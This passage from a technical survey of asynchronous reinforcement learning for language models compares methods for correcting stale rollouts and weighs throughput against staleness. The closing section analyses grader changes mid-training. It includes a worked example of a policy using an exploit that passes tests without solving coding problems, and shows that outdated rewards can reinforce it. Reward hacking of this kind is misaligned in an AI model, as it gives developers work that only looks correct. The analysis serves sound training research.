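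Suppose four tokens with positive advantages have log-ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The average squared log-ratio is 0.26, which is above M2PO's limit, so M2PO removes the last token. The average square of the other three is 0.018, which is within the limit, so they all stay. PPO would have clipped both the last token and the one with a log-ratio of 0.2, which has a ratio of 1.22.

The team tested M2PO on six models, with data 256 to 259 updates old. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

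| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, stale data | M2PO, stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

For the largest model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of stale tokens, while M2PO removed 0.06%. An M2PO threshold of 0.04 worked for every model tested, but training collapsed at much higher thresholds.

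M2PO trained on stale data beat GRPO trained on nearly fresh data on five of the six models. This doesn't mean that stale data is better, because the comparison changes both the objective and the lag, and M2PO might do even better on fresh data.

M2PO targets tokens with extreme ratios, whereas Tian and colleagues traced collapse to ordinary-looking tokens that follow a token with a very low ratio in a below-average answer. Their method, Mu-GRPO, filters the text after such a low-ratio token and needs no batch statistics.

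### VCPO: smaller steps when few rollouts count

A batch with a low effective sample size contains less information than its size suggests, so the learner should take a smaller step. Huang and colleagues build this into VCPO (variance-controlled policy optimization), which starts from whole-rollout weights capped at 8. It then sets the learning rate to

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}}{\text{ESS}_{\text{on-policy}}}}$$

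VCPO scales the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the current effective sample size and a reference value from one or a few on-policy steps. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of the reference value, VCPO halves the learning rate. The square root follows a rule of thumb for optimizers such as AdamW, that a batch four times as large allows twice the learning rate. VCPO calculates the effective sample size from the uncapped importance weights, so that the cap doesn't hide a drop.

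VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from each reward. A rollout with weight $w_i$, reward $R_i$ and gradient $g_i$ contributes $w_i(R_i - b)g_i$ to the update. To minimize the variance, VCPO minimizes the average of $w_i^2(R_i-b)^2\|g_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^\star = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

Suppose only the last rollout in the earlier batch, with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, earned a reward of 1. With the ordinary average of 0.25 as a baseline, that rollout's gradient gets a coefficient of 5 × 0.75 = 3.75. If the gradients are equally large, VCPO's baseline is 25/28, or 0.89, and the coefficient falls to 0.54, so that rollout no longer dominates the update. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update if the importance weights are exact, but it adds some bias if they are capped.

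The new baseline requires the gradient size of every rollout, which would normally take a second backward pass. Huang and colleagues avoid this by accumulating two sums, one with rewards and one without, and combining them once they know $b^\star$. This makes each step 19% longer instead of doubling the backward pass time.

| Task | Maximum lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
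| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

In a further test with lags of up to 128 updates, VCPO remained stable and matched synchronous training. Each of the two changes helped on its own, and they worked best together. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. A small KL penalty didn't prevent collapse. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and none were mixture-of-experts models.

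### GAC: less movement in a repeated direction

If stale data biases several updates the same way, the errors build up. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, look for this pattern by measuring the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients:

$$c_t = \frac{\langle g_t, g_{t-1}\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|}$$

A similarity of 0 means the two gradients are perpendicular, and 1 means they point the same way. In synchronous training, the similarity usually stayed within 0.05 of zero. In some runs with stale data, it rose well before training collapsed. At a lag of 16, for example, it started rising around step 80, and the collapse came around step 150.

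GAC (gradient alignment control) leaves the gradient alone if the similarity is at most 0.05 in either direction, and skips the update entirely at 0.3 or above. In between, it splits the gradient into a part along the previous gradient, $g_\parallel$, and a perpendicular part, $g_\perp$, then shrinks only the first:

$$g_t' = \frac{0.05}{|c_t|}\,g_\parallel + g_\perp$$

At a similarity of 0.2, GAC keeps a quarter of the repeated movement and all of the perpendicular movement. It needs memory for one extra copy of the gradient but no extra pass through the model.

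At a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B reached 53.7% with GAC, 53.8% with synchronous GRPO and 48.0% with stale GRPO. Across four models, stale GRPO fell 3.5 to 7.4 points below synchronous training, while GAC stayed within about half a point of it using the same thresholds for every model.

The theory behind GAC is less conclusive. Xu and colleagues prove a convergence bound that worsens with bias, but the term for alignment with earlier gradients, taken alone, improves it. They argue that alignment is harmful because it increases the bias, which the experiments don't measure directly.

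### Capping a group's average weight

Capping each rollout's weight separately changes which rollouts matter within a group. He and colleagues instead scale the whole group by the same factor. If $\bar\rho$ is the average whole-rollout ratio in the group, group-mass capping multiplies every ratio by

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1+\epsilon}{\bar\rho}\right)$$

Group-mass capping multiplies every weight in a group by the same factor, which preserves the relative weights and therefore the direction of the group's update. For example, a group with ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 5 has an average of 2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the factor is 0.6, so the weights become 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 3. Capping each weight at 2 would instead give 1, 1, 1 and 2, which changes the relative weights.

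Exact ratios average 1 over many rollouts from the behavior policy. As groups get larger, their averages move closer to 1 and need less capping, so the bias shrinks. The bias from capping each ratio separately does not shrink this way. But scaling a group doesn't change its effective sample size, and in the example the last rollout still has five-eighths of the total weight. The method limits how much an uneven group can change the model, but it doesn't make the weights within the group more even.

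He and colleagues simulated a pipeline in which longer rollouts arrived later, with an average lag of about 140 to 160 updates. They compared group-mass capping with GRPO, GAC, VCPO and TIC-GRPO, which drops every rollout whose ratio exceeds a limit. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with several answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
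|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| GAC | 21.5% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| VCPO | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| Group-mass capping | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

Group-mass capping had the highest average for every model when tokens were sampled, but TIC-GRPO was slightly ahead at 4 billion parameters when the models always chose the most likely next token. The paper describes GAC as an improvement on GRPO, but in these averages GAC was slightly worse for two of the three models. This doesn't contradict GAC's original results, since Xu and colleagues tested lags of at most 32, but success at a lag of 16 is poor evidence that a method will work at a lag of 150.

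### Objectives that don't use the behavior policy

If an objective doesn't contain the behavior policy's probabilities, a wrong or extreme importance ratio can't disrupt it. Online DPO has this property, as does SAN (self-anchored normalization), which Pan developed. SAN measures how surprising each token is to the current policy, $\ell_t = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and compares it with the average for the rollout, $\bar\ell$. Each token gets the weight

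$$w_t = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\bar\ell}{\ell_t}\right)$$

A token four times as surprising as the average gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting reduces the influence of text the current policy would rarely write, whatever the reason.

Much of SAN's initial lead over truncated importance weights came from errors in the setup. In one of Pan's two training systems, a script overwrote the random seed for the truncated runs, so three runs meant to use different data orders all used the same one. After correction, the two methods finished about level. In the other system, the queue that simulated a lag of 32 supplied the same 48 rollouts for the first 33 updates, and the truncated runs later fell to a reward of zero. With a new batch for every update, the truncated runs learned steadily and reached 67–68% accuracy, compared with 75–77% for SAN.

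*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, from Bartoldson and colleagues, takes a different approach. The KL-penalized objective described earlier has a known best policy, which multiplies the initial probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Trajectory balance trains the model to satisfy that equation directly. For $K$ answers to the same prompt, the loss is

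$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\log \hat Z + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_i \mid x)} - \frac{r_i}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\log \hat Z$ is the value that makes the terms in parentheses average to zero. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The loss is zero when training has raised the probability of the better answer, relative to the worse one, by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. This target is the same whether the answers came from the current policy or one 100 updates old.

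Objectives like this avoid unstable importance weights, but the age of the data still affects what the model learns. A neural network can't satisfy the equation for every possible answer at once, and training on old rollouts makes it fit answers that it may no longer write.

### Why do tests of M2PO disagree?

M2PO matched on-policy training at a lag of 256 in its original tests, but Xu and colleagues found that it scored well below on-policy training at a lag of 16. Both teams trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the same mathematics dataset. The averages below cover only the seven benchmarks both teams used.

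| Method | Original M2PO tests | GAC team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fresh or nearly fresh data | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| GRPO, stale data | 43.7% (lag 256) | 48.0% (lag 16) |
| M2PO, stale data | 52.3% (lag 256) | 49.8% (lag 16) |

M2PO recovered all 7.4 points lost to staleness in the first set of tests, but only 1.8 of the 5.7 points lost in the second.

M2PO did worse at the shorter lag, and neither the learning rate nor the definition of lag explains why. Both teams used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Zheng, Zhao and Chen count individual updates, with four in each training step, while Xu and colleagues count optimization steps. Even if each of those optimization steps contained four updates, Xu and colleagues' lag of 16 would be only 64 updates, which is still the shorter lag.

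The sampling settings are a more plausible cause. The original tests sampled from the model's full distribution at temperature 1. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up 5% of the probability. If the recorded probabilities don't reflect both changes, the importance ratios that M2PO uses to decide which tokens to remove will be wrong. Xu and colleagues also added a small KL penalty and a small reward for varied output, but these seem less likely to explain such a large gap.

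How the teams chose which scores to report could also matter. Zheng, Zhao and Chen report scores from the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which does not show any later decline. In the curves from Xu and colleagues, M2PO's reward and accuracy fluctuate and sometimes drop sharply, so a later checkpoint could score much lower than the best one.

Results for M2PO in other tests are also mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that M2PO reached an average of 56.9% in a strongly off-policy test on Qwen3-8B, only 1.4 points behind the paper's own method. In the single-turn comparison with PACE described earlier, M2PO recovered about half of the accuracy lost to staleness. But when Huang and colleagues used M2PO with its recommended threshold at a lag of up to 12, it sometimes removed nearly every token, and training collapsed.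 Reducing the lag to 10 did not reliably help.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the mix of rollout ages in their batches was responsible. Some of their rollouts contained tokens from several policy versions, while the original M2PO tests used data of almost uniform age. Their GPUs also had an unusually large numerical mismatch, and each batch contained 64 rollouts instead of 512.

The evidence for M2PO is good when all the data is about equally old, but weak for pipelines that generate continuously and mix ages within a batch. To resolve the disagreement, researchers could repeat the test at a lag of 16 with temperature 1 and the full distribution, then mix ages in a separate step. They should also check for errors like the ones Pan found, since a faulty implementation of a baseline can be mistaken for a weak method.

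### The reward stays the same

Like the importance ratio itself, all of these methods leave the reward attached to a rollout unchanged.

Suppose a faulty test gave a broken program a reward of 1, and the developers have since fixed the test. If the current policy is as likely to write each token as the old one was, every importance ratio is 1. M2PO then keeps every token, decoupled PPO gives them full weight, and VCPO detects no drop in effective sample size, so the learner reinforces the broken program as if the data were fresh. With trajectory balance, the outdated reward is part of the target, so the model would learn the wrong probability even with unlimited training. The pipeline has to rescore the program or discard it.

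## When does extra throughput stop paying for the staleness it brings?

The extra throughput outweighs the harm from staleness for roughly the first two training steps of lag. That much lag removes most of the waiting for slow rollouts and makes training about 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast, depending on the system. Further lag adds little speed, so even a small loss of learning per rollout can make the pipeline learn more slowly overall.

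### Learning speed is a product of two factors

Piché and colleagues write the speed of learning as

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta n}\times\frac{\Delta n}{\Delta t}$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $t$ is time, and $n$ is the number of rollouts the learner has processed. The reward gained per hour is therefore the reward gained per rollout times the number of rollouts per hour. More lag usually lowers the first factor and raises the second.

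This gives a simple break-even rule. Suppose a synchronous pipeline gains $g$ reward per rollout and processes $q$ rollouts per hour, so it learns at a speed of $gq$. An asynchronous pipeline processes $s$ times as many rollouts, and each one keeps a fraction $v$ of its value. Its speed is

$$(vg)(sq) = sv \times gq$$

The asynchronous pipeline learns faster than the synchronous one only if $sv > 1$, or $v > 1/s$, where $s$ is its throughput and $v$ is the value of each rollout, both relative to the synchronous pipeline. If it doubles throughput and each rollout loses 30% of its value, it learns 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as fast. With doubled throughput, it stays ahead as long as each rollout loses less than half its value. With only 1.2 times the throughput, that limit falls to about 17%.

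The same rule applies to each increase in lag. To decide whether to raise a staleness limit from 4 to 8, developers should compare throughput at 8 with throughput at 4, not with a synchronous system's throughput. A pipeline can far outperform synchronous training and still be one that would do better with less lag.

The value of $s$ also depends on the baseline. TIDE, the on-policy system described earlier, ran up to 1.36 times as fast as ordinary synchronous training. An asynchronous pipeline that runs twice as fast as ordinary training would be only 1.47 times as fast as TIDE at TIDE's top speed, so it would need to keep 68% of each rollout's value instead of 50%.

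### PipelineRL's factor of two

Piché and colleagues tested both factors by training the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5 on 17,000 mathematics problems. Each run made 1,000 updates, each using 1,024 rollouts. PipelineRL used 128 H100 GPUs, 48 for generation and 80 for training. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and rollouts close to the length limit received a small penalty.

PipelineRL compares its method with conventional training that does $G$ updates per round of generation. A larger $G$ keeps the GPUs busier but makes the data staler. At $G = 8$ and $G = 16$, conventional training gained as much reward per rollout as PipelineRL. At $G = 32$, it matched PipelineRL at first but later became slower and less stable, and at $G = 64$ it diverged.

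PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the best stable baseline, $G = 32$. Its throughput was also about twice as high, so nearly all of the speedup came from higher throughput.

Conventional training is slower because its GPUs run short of work. Even at $G = 32$, each of the 128 GPUs starts a round with only 256 rollouts. Piché and colleagues worked through an example with a batch size of 128 in which both systems have the same maximum lag. They measured speed in tokens per "flash", the shortest time in which a GPU could theoretically generate one token:

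| | Generation | Training | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, all 128 GPUs alternating | 18.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| PipelineRL, 44 generating and 84 training | 16.9 | 17.1 | 16.9 |

With enough rollouts in progress on each, 44 GPUs generate nearly as fast as 128 do in the conventional system. The conventional system must also stop generating while it trains, which lowers its overall speed to 10.7. PipelineRL is 1.57 times as fast in this example, which assumes that every rollout length up to the maximum is equally likely.

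The factor of two in the main experiment is partly an estimate, because the team never ran a conventional system on 128 GPUs. To get the learning curves, they made PipelineRL collect and shuffle the rollouts for $G$ updates before training on them. That reproduces the staleness of conventional training but not its speed, so they estimated the speed separately, using 16 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. They split the rollouts into eight batches, each equal to the share that 16 out of 128 GPUs would receive, and took the time of the slowest batch as the generation time. They then corrected the training time for the larger number of GPUs. (The paper's introduction gives the hardware as four nodes, which matches this estimate but not the 16-node PipelineRL run.)

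The reward per rollout comes from real training, but the conventional system's rollouts per hour come from a model of how it would scale. That estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes a quick switch between generation and training, which favors the conventional system. But it also uses only 64 simultaneous rollouts per GPU, and the team's measurements with short prompts show throughput rising up to 256 simultaneous rollouts, so a better-tuned conventional system might narrow the gap.

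Khatri and colleagues also found in-flight updates more efficient in the comparison described earlier, so the existence of an efficiency gain is more certain than its size.

The advantage of asynchronous training should also shrink when all rollouts have similar lengths, because conventional training then wastes little time waiting. It should also shrink when there are very few or very many GPUs. With few, each GPU has plenty of rollouts to work on in either design. With very many, the time to generate the longest rollout limits the speed of both designs.

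### AReaL's speedup

The most widely quoted speedup for asynchronous training, "up to 2.77 times", comes from Fu and colleagues. They compared AReaL with a synchronous version of itself and with verl, an open-source library. They estimated verl's training hours from its measured throughput. In each comparison, all the systems ran the same number of PPO steps on the same number of machines.

| Model | Synchronous AReaL | verl | AReaL | Speedup over synchronous AReaL | Speedup over verl |
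|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 41.0 h | 33.6 h | 14.8 h | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| 7B, mathematics | 57.7 h | 52.1 h | 25.4 h | 2.27 | 2.05 |
| 14B, code | 48.8 h | 44.4 h | 21.9 h | 2.23 | 2.03 |
| 32B, code | 51.1 h | 46.4 h | 31.1 h | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The 2.77-fold speedup is the largest in eight comparisons and comes from testing the smallest model against the slower baseline. For the largest model, AReaL was about one and a half times as fast as verl. In accuracy, three of the four models scored within 0.2 points of their synchronous counterparts, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 points higher. With $v$ close to 1, nearly all of the extra throughput produced faster learning.

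### How much staleness did AReaL need?

Fu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model at several staleness limits, with both standard PPO and the decoupled objective, which centers the clip on a recent policy. The limit is measured in training steps, each containing four updates, and every run lasted 250 steps. The accuracy columns below show the average score on four mathematics benchmarks, where the model started at 52.3%.

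| Staleness limit | Throughput (thousand tokens per second) | Accuracy, standard PPO | Accuracy, decoupled PPO | Relative learning speed, decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128.7 | 62.1% | 62.1% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 269.3 | 61.4% | 62.3% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 356.6 | 61.0% | 62.1% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 356.6 | 43.0% | 62.2% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 371.7 | 58.1% | 61.1% | 2.6 |
| 16 | 382.4 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 2.6 |
| None | 396.8 | 56.9% | 59.0% | 2.1 |

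Throughput nearly triples when the staleness limit rises from 0 to 2, but removing the limit adds only another 11%. Fu and colleagues set the limit to 8 for their main mathematics runs, but in this test a limit of 2 gave 96% as much throughput as a limit of 8.

The last column applies the break-even rule by multiplying the throughput, relative to a limit of 0, by the share of the synchronous run's accuracy gain that the model kept after the same number of steps. With no limit, for example, the model gained 6.7 points, 68% of the synchronous run's 9.9, at 3.08 times the throughput, which gives 2.1. By this measure, the model learned fastest at limits of 2 and 4. Going from a limit of 4 to no limit would have sped up learning only if the model had lost less than 10% of its gain, but it lost about a third.

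These figures are rough because the listed settings include only one random seed, and a half-point difference in accuracy changes the relative speed by about 5%. They may also overstate the relative speed of the stalest runs. Accuracy rises more slowly toward the end of training, so making up the last few points could take far more extra rollouts than an estimate proportional to the lost gain.

The objective determined whether the extra speed was usable. Standard PPO lost only about a point at staleness limits of 1 and 2, so it still learned much faster per hour than the synchronous run. At a limit of 4, it finished below its starting accuracy, which no speedup can make up for. It did better at 8, which suggests that the failure at 4 was bad luck and not part of a smooth trend. All the runs used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 40 times ScaleRL's, so standard PPO might tolerate more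 staleness at a lower rate.

### Why throughput levels off

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, derive a formula that helps to explain the plateau. If no rollout may be more than $\alpha$ versions old, and the GPUs are divided optimally between generation and training, the time per training step is at most

$$T \le W + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1}$$

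$W$ is the time a step would take if every GPU were always busy, and $L$ is the time to generate the longest rollout. A synchronous system waits for the longest rollout at every step. With a staleness limit of $\alpha$, a system can have $\alpha + 1$ batches of rollouts in progress, so it spreads that wait over $\alpha + 1$ steps.

Suppose $W$ and $L$ are both 20 minutes. The bound on step time is 40 minutes for synchronous training, 30 with a lag limit of one version, and 26.7 with a limit of two. The first version of lag saves 10 minutes and the second saves 3.3. Any further lag can save at most another 6.7 minutes in total, because a step can't take less than $W$.

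In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the plateau was even more abrupt. With 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, throughput rose by 28% over synchronous training at a lag limit of 1 and by 64% at a limit of 2, but higher limits added nothing. The second version of lag helped more than the first, which doesn't match the pattern in the formula, but the formula only gives an upper bound on the time. With 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, throughput was already at its highest at a limit of 1, only 25% above synchronous training, probably because eight GPUs couldn't generate rollouts any faster, however much lag was allowed.

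Lu and colleagues also looked for the smallest limit that gave the full throughput in other configurations:

| What they varied | Limit needed |
|---|---|
| Model size, 0.6B to 8B | 2 for every size |
| Maximum length, 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 1 |
| Maximum length, 32,000 tokens | 2 |
| 32 rollouts per step | 4 |
| 64 to 256 rollouts per step | 2 |

Small batches need more lag because a single slow rollout holds up a larger share of the work. Agent training may also need more lag because some rollouts take hours while most take minutes.

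In a separate test, staleness limits of 2 and 8 both gave about the same accuracy as synchronous training, even with plain GRPO. However, there was little reason to use the limit of 8 on this hardware.

Even a staleness limit of 1 can make training much faster. *Relax* (2026), a paper on another training engine, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained 1.76 times as fast with a lag of 1 as when the GPUs alternated between generation and training. Both runs reached the same final reward.

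### The cost of a lower learning rate

Staleness can also slow learning indirectly, if developers have to lower the learning rate to keep training stable. In the sweep by Song and colleagues, the highest stable learning rate fell roughly as $1/S$, where $S$ is the synchronization interval. They didn't measure how this affects training time, so the argument below is an inference from their result.

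Assume that the progress from each update is proportional to the learning rate. A run at the stability boundary has a learning rate of $c/S$, for some constant $c$. If it makes $U(S)$ updates per hour, then

$$\text{learning speed} \propto \frac{c\,U(S)}{S}$$

Doubling $S$ halves the progress per update, so the pipeline has to make twice as many updates per hour merely to break even.

A longer interval is unlikely to save that much time. Suppose each update takes $u$ minutes and each weight transfer adds a wait of $w$ minutes. The average time per update is $u + w/S$, and doubling $S$ halves only the second term. This would double the pipeline's speed only if updates took no time. If $u$ and $w$ are both one minute, going from $S = 8$ to $S = 16$ cuts the average from 67.5 seconds to 63.8. The pipeline then makes 6% more updates per hour, but each is worth half as much, so it learns 53% as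 fast as before.

Under these assumptions, a longer interval can bring a net benefit only while a run is below the boundary, where developers can raise $S$ without changing the learning rate.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that progress is proportional to the learning rate. With noisy gradients, halving the learning rate may reduce progress by less than half. A better objective than plain GRPO could also allow a higher learning rate at the same interval. But lowering the learning rate can still slow progress, as Huang and colleagues found when they cut it to a tenth.

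### Equal updates, equal rollouts or equal hours?

Researchers can compare two pipelines after the same number of updates, the same number of rollouts, or the same number of hours, and the winner can be different each time. Suppose three pipelines train the same model to the same accuracy:

| Pipeline | Rollouts per update | Updates per hour | Updates needed | Rollouts needed | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
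| Synchronous | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 100,000 | 16.7 |
| Asynchronous, large batch | 1,000 | 15 | 130 | 130,000 | 8.7 |
| Asynchronous, small batch | 500 | 24 | 180 | 90,000 | 7.5 |

The asynchronous pipeline with small batches takes the fewest hours and rollouts, even though it needs the most updates. The synchronous pipeline takes the most hours, despite needing the fewest updates.

Comparing synchronous and asynchronous training at equal numbers of updates leaves out the benefit of asynchrony, which is that updates come more often. In the tests of PACE, synchronous training beat unfiltered asynchronous training within the same number of updates, but each synchronous update took 3.7 times as long in a timing test. In the asynchronous RLHF experiments, the two did about equally well after the same number of updates, so asynchronous training had the advantage because it took fewer hours.

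Comparing runs after the same number of rollouts isolates the harm from stale data, as long as batch sizes and other settings match. The count should include rollouts that the pipeline generated and then discarded, because they used compute too. Otherwise a strict filter will look more efficient than it is.

The best test of whether asynchrony was worth it is to compare synchronous and asynchronous systems after equal hours on the same hardware. If the systems use different numbers of GPUs, it is fairer to compare them at equal GPU-hours. But the result then also depends on how well the engineers tuned each system, as the gap between the two synchronous baselines for AReaL shows.

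The choice also depends on the compute budget, since Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at a small budget can be worse at a large one. The curve they fit to training runs can be used to estimate when a faster pipeline would lose its lead. Suppose a fresh pipeline starts at a pass rate of 0.30 and follows their final recipe, with a ceiling of 0.61 and half its gain after 2,542 GPU-hours. A staler pipeline reaches half its gain in half as many GPU-hours, but its ceiling is 0.58. The staler pipeline would be ahead for about the first 6,800 GPU-hours and behind after that. Its lower ceiling is hypothetical, since their own tests of lag showed no clear drop.

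## What happens to the training signal when the grader changes while rollouts are in flight?

If developers change the grader while rollouts are in flight, the learner trains on a mixture of old and new rewards. The importance ratio corrects for the older policy that generated a rollout, but it doesn't correct an outdated score. In GRPO, a change partway through grading a group can also create a false signal, because rollouts that did the same thing get different rewards. Most of what follows comes from the update equations, since researchers have measured grader staleness far less often than policy staleness.

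### Three problems that look alike

The learner may have a score from an old version of the grader, for example if the developers fixed a rubric while the rollout was in the queue. Rescoring the rollout with the new grader would correct the score.

A different problem arises when the grader stays the same but the policy starts producing outputs it wasn't built for. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions by searching documents. A fixed rubric might check whether the agent searched at all. Once the agent has learned to search, its mistakes become subtler, such as looking up the wrong person or answering too early, and the rubric misses them. Grader staleness is zero here, so rescoring would return the same score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also treats these as separate problems: a reward that changes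 during training, and a policy that exploits errors in an approximate reward. Developers can respond to the second by updating the grader, but any scores already in the pipeline are then outdated.

A correct score can also arrive late because grading is slow. If a judge takes eight minutes and the learner finishes an update every four, the rollout becomes two versions staler while it waits. This is ordinary policy staleness, which the importance ratio can address.

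*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) models late scores with an agent that sees its own actions in episode $k$ immediately but learns their costs (negative rewards) only at the end of episode $k + d_k$. For a closely related model, *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) proves a bound on regret, the extra cost compared with the best fixed policy. If the agent eventually learns the costs of all actions, not just its own, the bound over $K$ episodes with a total delay of $D$ is of order $\sqrt{K+D}$. Delaying each of 10,000 scores by three episodes would double it. Costs in these models can change between episodes, but a late cost still counts toward the goal, whereas after a rubric fix developers no longer want the old reward to count.

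Scoring rollouts earlier makes the scores available sooner, but it can increase grader staleness because the grader has more time to change before the learner uses them. The system in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) scores each rollout as soon as it finishes, without waiting for the rest of the batch, which cut the time spent in the reward stage by about 85%.

### What the importance ratio leaves behind

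Suppose policy version $i$ wrote a rollout $y$ for prompt $x$, grader version $j$ gave it the score $r_j(x,y)$, and the learner uses it at version $t$. With an exact whole-rollout ratio and no clipping, the rollout contributes

$$g_{i,j,t} = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_i(y \mid x)}\; r_j(x,y)\;\nabla \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

To get the average update, multiply by the probability that version $i$ writes each rollout and add everything up:

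$$\sum_y \pi_i(y \mid x)\,g_{i,j,t} = \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\,r_j(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_t(y \mid x) = \nabla J_j(\pi_t)$$

Here $J_j(\pi_t)$ is the current policy's expected reward under grader $j$. The old policy $\pi_i$ cancels out but the old reward $r_j$ remains, so the learner updates the current policy to increase its expected reward under the old grader.

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) uses the same cancellation for environments that change over time, such as a car whose tires wear down. Reweighting an old episode gives an unbiased estimate of how well a new policy would have done under the rewards and conditions of that episode, but not of how well it would do today.

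If the grader is now at version $m$, the learner should follow $\nabla J_m(\pi_t)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

$$\nabla J_j(\pi_t) = \nabla J_m(\pi_t) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[(r_j(x,y) - r_m(x,y))\,\nabla\log\pi_t(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{reward-difference term}}$$

The reward-difference term doesn't contain $i$, so it is just as large for rollouts from the newest policy. It is a bias, so a larger batch doesn't remove it either. Capped or token-level ratios also leave some policy error, but they don't change $r_j$.

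Some grader changes don't cause this error. If the new version scores every answer 0.2 lower, the error is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so the learner can't raise or lower them all together. The error is also zero if the two versions disagree only on outputs that the policy never writes.

The error matters most when the two versions disagree about something the policy does some of the time. Suppose the policy solves a coding problem honestly in 70% of its attempts, with an average reward of 0.4. In the other 30% it uses an exploit, a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem. The old tests give the exploit a 1 and the fixed tests give it a 0. If a single parameter, the log-odds of using the exploit, controls the choice, its gradient is $0.3 \times 0.7$ times the gap in reward between the exploit and an honest attempt:

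- With the old tests: 0.21 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.126
- With the fixed tests: 0.21 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.084

The reward-difference term is 0.21 × (1 − 0) = 0.21. It reverses the update, so the learner makes the exploit more common instead of rarer.

### A batch with several grader versions optimizes their average

After a change, a batch usually contains scores from both versions. If a fraction $w_j$ of the scores comes from version $j$, and the version has nothing to do with the content of the rollout, the average update is

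$$\sum_j w_j\,\nabla J_j(\pi_t) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,r_j(x,y)\Big]$$

The learner therefore optimizes a weighted average of the old and new rewards. In the coding example, with a share $w$ of old scores in the batch, the gradient is $0.126w - 0.084(1-w)$. This is positive, and so reinforces the exploit, as long as old scores make up more than 40% of the batch.

Chandak and colleagues point out that methods that train on all past data equally always lag behind the current objective. They instead fit a trend to past performance and optimize a forecast, which can give some old data a negative weight. This approach assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's own actions don't cause the changes. But a rubric fix is abrupt, and developers often make one because of something the policy did.

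In an asynchronous pipeline, the grader version does depend on the rollout. Of several rollouts that start together, the slow ones finish later, so the new grader is more likely to score them. The weights then vary from rollout to rollout, and the learner optimizes

$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j(x,y)\,r_j(x,y)$$

where $w_j(x,y)$ is the probability that version $j$ scores rollout $y$.

Changing the grader while rollouts are in flight can distort training even when the change would otherwise be harmless. For example, a new rubric might score every answer 0.2 lower than the old one. If the old rubric grades all the rollouts that take less than ten minutes and the new one grades all the longer ones, every short rollout gets a bonus of 0.2. The learner will push the policy toward shorter answers, although neither rubric includes length as a criterion.

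### A GRPO group on both sides of a rubric fix

GRPO makes the problem worse because it compares rollouts within a group. Suppose four rollouts for the same prompt all use the same exploit, and the developers fix the rubric at minute 15:

| Rollout finishes at | Rubric | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with either rubric alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | Old | 1 | +1 | 0 |
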